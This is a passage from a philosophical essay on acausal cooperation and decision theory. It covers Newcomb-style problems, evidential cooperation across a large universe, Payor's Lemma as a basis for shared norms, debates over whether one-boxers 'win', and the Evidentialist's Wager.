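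*Good and Real* (2009), a review of Drescher's book on the blog Bayesian Investor, agrees with the book's conclusions but not with its reasoning. Drescher places his subjunctive relation between correlation and causation. The reviewer can't see why it should count for more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to causation, and would rather say that taking one box *causes* the money to be there. The problem is worse when the boxes are transparent. If the relation is only a correlation, it disappears when you see the million. If it is causation, you have to believe that taking both boxes would cause the full box in front of you to have been empty. Drescher can't settle the matter because he has no formal theory of the relation.

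### Deciding before you know

Oesterheld supports this kind of cooperation in a different way. A player in the donation game writes "cooperate" on her card and takes it to the post office. The postal worker, whose predictions are nearly perfect, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so she should defect. She should also defect if he says that all 19 will cooperate. He tells every player what the others will do, so nearly everyone defects, and they are each worse off than if nobody had heard anything.

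The players could avoid this by committing themselves beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker says. Oesterheld generalises the point with a problem known as counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth:

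0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

After the coin lands tails, paying only costs you $100. An updateless agent sticks to the earlier plan and pays anyway. She also cooperates after hearing from the postal worker, and she leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million.

An updateless agent therefore has the reason that Drescher's third step requires, but it is harder to say what reason anyone else has. A person who would have gained by committing herself, but never did, can ask why she should now act as if she had. Oesterheld knows of arguments for updatelessness that don't appeal to commitment, but he calls them less obvious and not well established, and leaves them aside.

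In a discussion of *acausal normalcy*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, one reader suggests that where children have strong duties to their parents, parents bring up a child partly because they can foresee that the child will look after them in old age. The child gets the benefit first, and nothing he does later can cause it, much as with the visible million. Another reader objects that people look after their parents in response to the past, not to shape it. This seems to describe most families better, because parents can't foresee a small child's character well enough for the acausal reason to be strong, and gratitude explains the same behaviour without it.

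### Animals, infants and the powerless

In an ordinary bargain, a powerful person has no reason to help somebody who can't help him in return. Drescher argues that he does have a reason, because a person who helps those weaker than himself can expect people stronger than he is to help him. Oesterheld agrees that we should help cooperators who can't help us, since agents who can help us, but whom we can't help, may choose as we do. But a person gains nothing from this policy if he is sure that nobody is stronger than he is.

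On Oesterheld's view, you also gain acausally only by helping other superrational cooperators, which excludes any being that can't reason in this way. A general policy of helping the weak would protect animals and infants as well, but self-interested agents would choose a narrower one. Suppose that an agent loses 1 by helping someone and gains 10 by being helped, and that each agent can help one weaker reasoner and one animal. If everyone who thinks alike helps both, each ends up with 10 − 2 = 8. If they all help only the reasoner, each ends up with 10 − 1 = 9. The objection to Dennis's rule doesn't apply to this narrower policy, because every agent whose decision matters can follow it and still receive help. Whether animals and infants are helped then depends on whether enough of the cooperators happen to care about them.

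### Morality or extended self-interest?

Drescher says his reasoning begins to sound like the Golden Rule and the categorical imperative, but that the choice to cooperate is "still ultimately grounded in your own goals". Kant would not accept this as a basis for duty, because he thought a duty binds people whatever they want. In his view, somebody who cooperates to get $99 is only being prudent.

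A defender of Drescher could answer that a reason to be moral doesn't have to be a person's motive for being moral. Critch points out that evolution and discussion can turn a value that people hold for its usefulness into one they hold for its own sake. Someone who simply cares about fairness might do everything Drescher's argument supports without thinking about payoffs.

But acausal reasoning doesn't always lead to fair behavior. In the original story, "cooperating" means that two criminals keep quiet and get light sentences. A gang whose members think alike has the same acausal reason to stick together as a village whose members help each other. Whether a player has reason to cooperate also depends on how much they could gain by defecting. If defecting against a cooperator paid $200 instead of $100, a player would need to be about 67% confident of a match before cooperating, up from 50.5%.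 By this reasoning, someone who was 60% confident should cooperate at $100 and cheat at $200, yet we don't usually excuse people for cheating because they had a lot to gain.

### Cooperating across a large universe

Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality usually don't hold on Earth, because we have better evidence about what other people will do than our own choices provide. He applies superrationality to people we can't observe. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out the premises for this. The universe is probably vast or infinite and contains huge numbers of civilisations that can never affect each other. Some of them probably contain agents so similar to us that our choices are evidence about theirs. These agents may have different goals and care about what happens in places they can't reach, so there could be gains from trade.

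Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and there is very little of it left where you live. You could reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to you, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth nothing to you but 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art and interesting things lives in a world with plenty of both. Her world also has a great deal of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little of what she values. If she reasons as you do, your choice to help with her goals is evidence that she is helping with yours.

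Even weak correlations can be enough because there are so many agents. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but that our cooperating makes each of the rest 1% more likely to cooperate. If a billion agents do correlate with us, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. He argues that some gain is almost certain across a billion nearly independent cases, so this isn't a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. This is right if the 1% figure is right. But if we are wrong about how our choices relate to those of distant strangers, we are probably wrong about all of them together, and a larger universe doesn't make that mistake less likely. The Evidentialist's Wager, an argument about what to do when unsure which decision theory is correct, also relies on these large numbers.

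Some distant agents might also do the opposite of what we do, but Oesterheld argues that opposites can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing. Any number of agents, however, can do the same thing as each other. Evolution also seems unlikely to produce many agents who reason as we do and then do the opposite.

The larger version of the argument doesn't apply to everyone. Somebody who wants only a comfortable life gains nothing from what happens in another galaxy and so has no reason to take part. Drescher's argument was meant for self-interested people, but Oesterheld's gives a reason only to those who already care about events far away. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of this work, says in its *Overview* of the subject that the subject isn't currently one of its research priorities, though its list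 of publications has headings up to 2025.

### Norms that support themselves

Critch thinks we should ask which norms civilisations in general would accept, instead of concentrating on trades with particular distant civilisations. He thinks moral philosophers have long been asking roughly this question. A norm is a good candidate if agents who reflect on whether to support it, knowing that others are reflecting in the same way, would all end up supporting it.

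This sounds circular, but Critch points to a short theorem called Payor's Lemma, a relative of the Löb's theorem that caused trouble at the troll bridge. Let x be "every civilisation supports the norm". Suppose that all of them provably follow this policy: if we can prove that *x is true if x is provable*, we support the norm. Then:

1. If x is true, then "x is true if x is provable" is also true.
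2. Step 1 is a matter of logic, so if x is provable, "x is true if x is provable" is provable too.
3. According to the policy, if "x is true if x is provable" is provable, then x is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, x is true if x is provable.
5. That completes a proof of "x is true if x is provable", so it is provable.
6. According to the policy, x is true, and every civilisation supports the norm.

Nobody has to simulate anybody else, and the reasoning doesn't go on for ever. But the proof works for any norm. If every civilisation had this policy towards the norm "give a tenth of your resources to the largest civilisation", they would all support it. The lemma shows how agents can agree on a norm once they are all conditionally willing to, but it doesn't show which norms deserve support or why an unwilling agent should become willing.

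Critch suggests that widely shared norms are likely to include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a nation's border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He expects civilisations to agree on this because no living thing or society can exist without boundaries. That gives each civilisation a reason to want others to respect its boundaries, but it doesn't yet give a civilisation that nobody threatens a reason to respect anyone else's. A commenter on the essay asks why alien civilisations would treat humans well when we can contribute so little in return, which is the problem of the powerless on a larger scale.

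Wei Dai, another commenter, asks why we should expect norms at all, when civilisations could instead work out what they ultimately value and merge their goals. Critch replies that they would first have to agree on how to merge them, for example by adding their values together or multiplying them. They would also need protection against any civilisation that exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share.

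### Would the compromise be objectively good?

Oesterheld does propose a merger. Every cooperator should act to maximise the same weighted sum:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u measures how well things go by one cooperator's values, and the weights ensure that everyone gains equally from the compromise. He thinks people who followed it would promote ordinary cooperation and moral reflection, and try to ensure that future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory.

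This sum has much of what people want from objective goodness. It is the same for every cooperator, and any of them can be mistaken about it. Oesterheld offers only weak evidence about what distant agents value, drawn from theories of biological and cultural evolution. The sum also nearly passes the test in which we imagine approving of cruelty. Humans are a tiny fraction of the cooperators, so if we all came to enjoy cruelty, the best compromise would hardly change.

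The compromise would change if enough of the other agents did. Suppose some cruel practice is worth 3 to each agent who likes it and −2 to each agent who hates it, and that all agents have equal weight. If 10% of them like it, its average value is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5. If 90% like it, the average is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5. No single agent's opinion settles whether the compromise favours cruelty, but that fact depends on which agents exist. In this respect the view resembles Lewis's dispositional theory, with a much larger "we".

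There is also little reason to expect the agents who exist to have good values. Wei Dai suspects that much of Critch's "acausal economy" may consist of AIs with goals their makers never intended. Another commenter expects the civilisations that expand most aggressively to control the most resources. The choice of weights is also a problem, because equal gains is one of several standards of fairness, and agents who disagreed about fairness would choose different weights. Neither EDT nor updatelessness determines which standard they should use, so a compromise meant to provide a basis for ethics seems to depend on a prior ethical judgement about fairness.

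Moral realism avoids this dependence on who exists. Timothy Williamson defends it in *Good as Usual* (2025), arguing that moral claims often state mind-independent truths, many of which we know. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, replies that even if Williamson is right, knowing as a matter of fact what we ought to do doesn't settle what to do. Somebody who accepts an acausal argument for cooperating doesn't face that question in the same form, since the argument starts from what she already wants. But her reason lasts only while she wants those things and believes that others are reasoning as she does. A realist can welcome the argument as an extra reason for selfish people to behave well, and still hold that cruelty would be bad in a universe where most agents had agreed to it.

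## Is there an objective fact about which decision theory is right?

A causal decision theorist rejects the first step of acausal arguments for cooperation. If she is wrong to reject it, something must make her wrong. We might find out whether she is wrong by having followers of each theory face the same decisions many times and seeing who ends up better off.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers think they have already won this contest. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, set out their argument in four steps, which Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes with slight changes:

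1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box get more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So taking one box foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price infer that taking one box is rational. The first step of their argument follows from the description of the problem, so nobody needs to test it.

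Two-boxers usually reply, as Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?*, that one-boxers do better but not because they choose better. Wells develops this reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the chooser has blue eyes, and leaves it empty otherwise. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers will be far richer, but because of their eye color, and each of them would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have, people with that property get a chance at the million and other people don't.

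In Bluecomb, unlike in Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes, because someone who knows the colour of her eyes learns nothing about the opaque box from her own choice. The example shows that one group can be richer without choosing better, but not that this is true of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed attacks the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more than $1,000. He compares their situation with a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the free will debate. A woman does something of her own accord, but a hidden device would have made her do it if she had been about to choose otherwise. Frankfurt's followers say she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't use lack of opportunity to defend two-boxing. His argument doesn't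 affect two-boxers who think she did have that opportunity.

### A fair game that evidentialists lose

Wells accepts that wealth is a sign of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities, so he designed a game in which they do. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A reliable predictor has guessed which she will do and set a light:

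- If the box holds the cheque and he expected her to take it for free, he turned the light on.
- If it holds the invoice and he expected her to pay, he turned the light off.
- Otherwise he tossed a coin to decide.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Paying $3,000 for a box that she could have for nothing seems foolish. But suppose she follows EDT, trusts the predictor completely, and sees that the light is on. If she pays, he expected her to pay, and then the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the probability of a cheque is only two-thirds. The evidential expected values are:

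| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 |

So if she looks, she will pay for the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she can work out that paying would lose her $2,000 on average, while taking the box for free would gain her $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT who faces the same odds looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average.

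An evidentialist could avoid the loss by committing at the start to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit either and still does better. He also points out that EDT would recommend switching to CDT for this game if that were possible.

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells's example is one decision problem in which evidentialists do worse. He finds four possible decision problems in it and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed's complaint is that the players don't start from the same position, since one knows she will later follow EDT and the other knows she will later follow CDT. Weatherson answers that players of Newcomb's problem also have different beliefs about their situation, since the one-boxer thinks her box is full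 and the two-boxer thinks hers is empty. He concludes that if such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument for one-boxing was unfair too.

### Coins and signals

Weatherson has his own case, in which the players' beliefs don't differ when they make different choices. A fair coin lands, and the player sees it but a demon doesn't. She says "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost perfectly, what she would say for each result. If her answer tells him nothing, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her winnings are:

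| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

If the coin lands heads, any sensible player says "Up", and the demon knows this. If it lands tails, her average winnings depend on what he predicted she would do in that case:

| | He predicted "Up" | He predicted "Down" |
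|---|---|---|
| She says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| She says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

A follower of EDT compares 34 with 44 and says "Down". Her answers then reveal how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses correctly, and she gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory favours "Up" because "Up" beats "Down" by 12 if she says "Up", while "Down" beats "Up" by only 4 if she says "Down". A follower of his theory says "Up" every time, so her answer gives the demon no information about the coin. The four outcomes are equally likely, and she averages 127.

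Other causal decision theorists disagree with Gallow about the case. Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would say "Down", as EDT recommends, and Spencer allows either. Weatherson argues that an evidentialist can't consistently treat average winnings as the test of a theory. He isn't defending Gallow's theory, which still yields lower average winnings than EDT in Newcomb's problem.

A small change to the prizes supports him. If the prize of 400 is reduced to 50, the player who always says "Up" averages 39.5, and EDT wins. But neither theory's advice has changed. Their advice differs only when the coin lands tails, and the 400 was available only on heads. So which theory wins depends on a prize that neither player can still get when their advice differs.

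An evidentialist who could commit to a plan before the toss would choose to say "Up" both times, because that plan has an evidential expected value of 127. Her problem, as in Wells's game, is that she chooses again at each step. Weatherson accepts that his case does not count against people who evaluate ways of deciding as a whole, as defenders of FDT do, though he thinks their theories fail for other reasons.

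### What counts as doing better?

Oesterheld argues that people have no agreed measure for comparing decision theories, even within a single problem, and that finding one is probably as hard as finding the right theory. Two measures give opposite results in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is right 99% of the time:

| Measure | Taking one box | Taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of the people who do it | $990,000 | $11,000 |
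| Gain over what the same person would have got by choosing differently | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |

The first measure is evidential expected value, calculated by counting people instead of using probabilities. The second assumes that the box would have had the same contents whatever the person chose, as a causal decision theorist does when choosing. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* defends a measure similar to the second, which judges a person's rationality by the wealth she creates, not the wealth she has. A defender of FDT would use a third measure, the average winnings of people who adopted a given way of deciding before anyone made predictions about them. Each theory therefore does best by the measure its own defenders use.

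Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, object to the common feeling among effective altruists that we can choose between decision theories by picking the one that "wins". They have heard the same argument used against people who decline to assign precise probabilities to the distant effects of their actions. In both disputes, the parties disagree about what counts as winning.

One side could be right even if there is no neutral way to test the two theories. Nobody can test the rules of logic without using some of them, yet few people conclude that logic is a matter of taste. But people who disagree about logic usually share enough rules to argue about the rest. One-boxers and two-boxers agree on nearly everything, including the arithmetic, and still can't settle whether to take one box or both.

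### Realism about rational choice

A realist about rational choice thinks there is a fact about what an agent should do, in addition to the facts about what her choice would cause and what it is evidence of. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and rationality*, argues that rejecting this view means giving up more than people tend to admit. He discusses the online "rationalist" community, whose members often call themselves anti-realists about what people should do. He finds it odd that many of them still research which decision theory is correct and worry about being wrong. They also seem to think that people should have credences that obey the laws of probability and should act on their own preferences.

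An anti-realist can still study the theories, because what each recommends and how its followers fare are mathematical questions. She can also ask which theory best fits her considered judgments. But she has more difficulty explaining what she is unsure of when she says that EDT might be correct. A realist can explain that easily, but he must also explain how anyone could find out whether EDT is correct. Observing boxes or predictors wouldn't help, because EDT's supporters and opponents expect to observe the same things. He has to rely on judgments about cases, and the people who have thought hardest about the cases disagree.

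Another possibility is that decision theories are tools, so asking which is correct is like asking which map projection is correct. A sailor can use a map that preserves angles and a tax collector one that preserves areas without disagreeing about the Earth. Similarly, evidential expected value measures how glad we should be to hear that somebody will choose an option, and causal expected value measures how much the choice itself would contribute to a good outcome. Someone designing an agent for a world full of predictors might want it to use FDT.

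This explains why each theory has seemed obviously right to somebody. It is less useful to the person in front of the boxes, who only wants to get money and needs to know how. She could ask which theory would get her the most money, but she needs a decision theory to answer that question.

### One fact for each case

Spencer is a realist who denies that any single decision theory is correct. As a consequentialist, he thinks that maximising actual value makes an option objectively permissible. Rational monists think that maximising one other quantity, such as causal or evidential expected value, always makes a choice rational. Spencer is a rational pluralist, and thinks this quantity can differ from one problem to another.

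Spencer's argument against monism relies on the case of the white and black buttons, where he thinks the agent should press with her left hand although her right hand would earn her $5 more. If we take the black button away, she has to press white and can only choose which hand to use. This is an ordinary Newcomb problem, and Spencer, a two-boxer, thinks she should use her right hand. So pressing white with her left hand is rational when the black button is there and irrational when it isn't.

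That rules out any quantity that, like height, compares two things the same way whatever else is present. If Ann is taller than Bob, she is still taller after Carol leaves the room. Causal and evidential expected value both have this property, so neither can match what is rational in every case. A one-boxer can reject the argument's first step, since she would use her left hand whether or not the black button is there.

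Other quantities do depend on which options are available. We can construct one that always matches by giving each rational option a 1 and every other option a 0, but that doesn't explain why the options with a 1 are rational. Spencer scores each quantity by the actual value that the agent expects from options that maximise it. On this account, the quantity that makes options rational in a given problem is the highest-scoring one that can guide her there. Actual value has the highest score but often can't guide her. Among quantities that depend only on her credences and desires, causal expected value scores highest. It can guide her in Newcomb's problem, so she should take both boxes. It can't guide her when choosing an option would make another look better, as with the Frustrater, so some other quantity must make options rational in those cases.

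Oesterheld's worry about measures applies to this score as well. Spencer calculates it from the agent's present credences about actual value, without updating them on what she chooses. A causal decision theorist calculates in the same way, so it isn't surprising that causal expected value does well. Spencer defends the score by saying he has found no plausible alternative that favours evidential expected value without sometimes ranking it above actual value itself. It is reasonable to require that a score never do this if options have an actual value that determines which is best, but a committed evidentialist may deny that they do.

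Pluralism of this kind does not make rationality a matter of personal taste. Spencer thinks that in every case there is a determinate fact about which options are rational, a claim he calls optimism. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has argued against optimism by proposing two principles that an adequate decision theory should satisfy and proving that no theory can satisfy both. Spencer rejects both principles because he thinks the left-handed choice in the button case refutes one and a version of Skyrms's three shells refutes the other.

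### Betting on evidential decision theory

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that someone who wants to help others and is unsure which theory is right should usually follow EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

In their example, one box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the other holds ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and none otherwise. The predictor is 99% reliable:

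EEV(one box) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

EEV(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

If EDT is correct, taking both boxes is worse by 8.8 lives. If CDT is correct, taking one box is worse by one life. Someone who is 99% confident in CDT and weights the stakes by her credences should take both boxes, because 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × 8.8.

But she may not be the only one choosing. Suppose n other agents elsewhere in space and time face similar problems, and that her taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same. This is evidence that they will save more lives, but she doesn't cause them to, so the stakes grow for EDT and stay the same for CDT. One-boxing comes out ahead when:

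0.01 × 8.8 × (1 + 0.01 × n) > 0.99 × 1

This holds when n is above 1,025. MacAskill and colleagues consider that a small number, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

They give several reasons for weighing the stakes this way. Suppose the clear box holds only a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold a million doses. Most people would leave the gum. Now suppose the clear box holds a million doses and the opaque box may hold a million doses and a stick of gum. It seems much more sensible to take both boxes. EDT recommends taking one box in each case and CDT recommends taking two, so someone who makes both choices isn't consistently following either theory. She is choosing as we would expect if she gave weight to both.

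Their other example is a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. With lives at stake, it seems reckless not to buy it. But on either theory, buying the book and then making the recommended choice is worse than making that choice straight away. Buying it makes sense only if there is something we ought to do when we are unsure which theory is right.

To add the stakes together, we have to measure them on the same scale. This is hard to do for two moral theories, but EDT and CDT use the same values and differ only in the probabilities, so MacAskill and colleagues let a life count equally on both. They argue that this doesn't automatically favor EDT. If the only other agent were an evil twin who donated half as much to a harmful cause whenever you donated to a good one, EDT would count the twin's donation against yours, and the stakes would be half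 as high for EDT as for CDT.

"The Evidentialist's Wager" treats two objections as unsolved. The first is a regress: if we should be unsure about decision theories, we should also be unsure about rules for dealing with that uncertainty, including the rule "just follow the theory you find most likely". The second is that it is unclear what kind of "ought" tells us to hedge between theories. In ethics, people say that someone who is unsure what is morally right can still ask what it is rational to do, but here the uncertainty is already about what is rational. The paper therefore concludes only that *if* we should hedge, we should generally follow evidential decision theory (EDT).

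Other difficulties concern the size of the universe. If agents who do the opposite of what we do outnumber the rest, an altruist should take both boxes, even if she is certain of EDT. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many lives are saved whatever she chooses, so the totals are equal. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing the options over larger and larger regions around the agent, but which option is better can then depend on where people are, even if the same people have the same lives.

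The arithmetic is also a reason for caution. If all 10¹⁶ people faced this problem and correlated with us at 1%, a credence in EDT of one in a trillion would be enough for us to take one box. In the infinite case, MacAskill and colleagues accept that any credence above zero would be enough. Someone who finds it absurd to act on a theory she almost completely rejects has a reason to doubt that she should simply multiply credences by stakes.

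The wager presupposes more facts about rationality than EDT and CDT do. A 1% credence in EDT is a credence that something is true, so an anti-realist who uses the wager must explain what that is. The wager also requires a fact about what someone ought to do when she doesn't know which theory is correct. In 1993, Nozick suggested instead that both theories have some authority over us, and that the numbers measure how much authority each has, not how likely each is to be true. An agent who gave EDT 1% of the authority would reach the same conclusion as the wager without believing that only one theory is correct. But then either some fact determines the 1%, or she chose it herself.

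### Would knowing the fact settle what to do?

Suppose the book from the future exists, and it proves that we ought to take both boxes. In his reply to Williamson's *Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane argues that even this wouldn't settle the matter. He accepts Williamson's moral realism, but points out that it makes facts about what we ought to do plentiful, because almost any way of sorting actions picks out a property. Our word "ought" stands for one property, and the word that people on Moral Twin Earth use in the same way stands for another, which Clarke-Doane calls ought-twin.

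Perhaps we ought to kill one person to save five, and ought-twin not to. A visitor who knows both facts still has to decide which to follow. Saying that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do. Even if everyone on both planets used "ought" for the same property, she could still wonder whether to act on that property, so the problem isn't about the meanings of words.

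Clarke-Doane applies the argument to every kind of ought, including the rational one, so it applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent "ought" to do whatever maximizes causal expected value and "ought-twin" to do whatever maximizes evidential expected value. She can know that she ought to take both boxes and ought-twin to take one, and still ask what to do.

He considers four answers:

- Knowing what we ought to do doesn't always motivate us, so it isn't surprising that a gap remains. Clarke-Doane says this misses the point. He is asking whether the agent has finished deliberating, not whether she feels like acting.
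- Our "ought" may stand for a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in reality. A causal decision theorist might hope this is true of causal expected value. He replies with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. If one community's word "tasty" happened to match a chemical element in its food, that wouldn't give the community better taste. And if "natural" means something like "worth following", there will be a natural-twin as well.
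- Perhaps there are few properties, and ought-twin isn't one of them. Williamson would have to give up his own view to say this, and we could still ask whether to consult the property that remains.
- Perhaps to know what we ought to do just *is* to have settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether "settled" states a fact here. If it does, there is also a fact about what is settled-twin. If it expresses a commitment, then the commitment ends the deliberation, not the fact.

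He thinks only non-cognitivists escape, because they hold that a judgment about what one ought to do is fundamentally a decision rather than a belief about a fact. A decision does end deliberation, since nobody can both take the second box and leave it.

The fourth answer is stronger than he allows. His argument applies just as well to belief. Someone may know that she ought, on her evidence, to believe it is raining, and ought-twin to believe it is dry. Most of us would say that if she understands what evidence is, she has no further question about what to believe. If that is right, the fact that we can always state another question doesn't show that one remains open. But the reply works less well for Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer who has read the book might fully understand the proof and still find it hard to see why she should give up a probable million.

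Clarke-Doane also doubts that we *need* to know what we ought to do. Someone who sees a child drowning has to know that the child is in danger and that she can reach him, but she doesn't have to check whether saving him would be good. This is plausible here because all the ordinary facts favor saving the child. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows how the prediction works and what each choice would pay under either prediction, but she still has to decide whether to compare her options by what they would cause or by what they would be evidence of.
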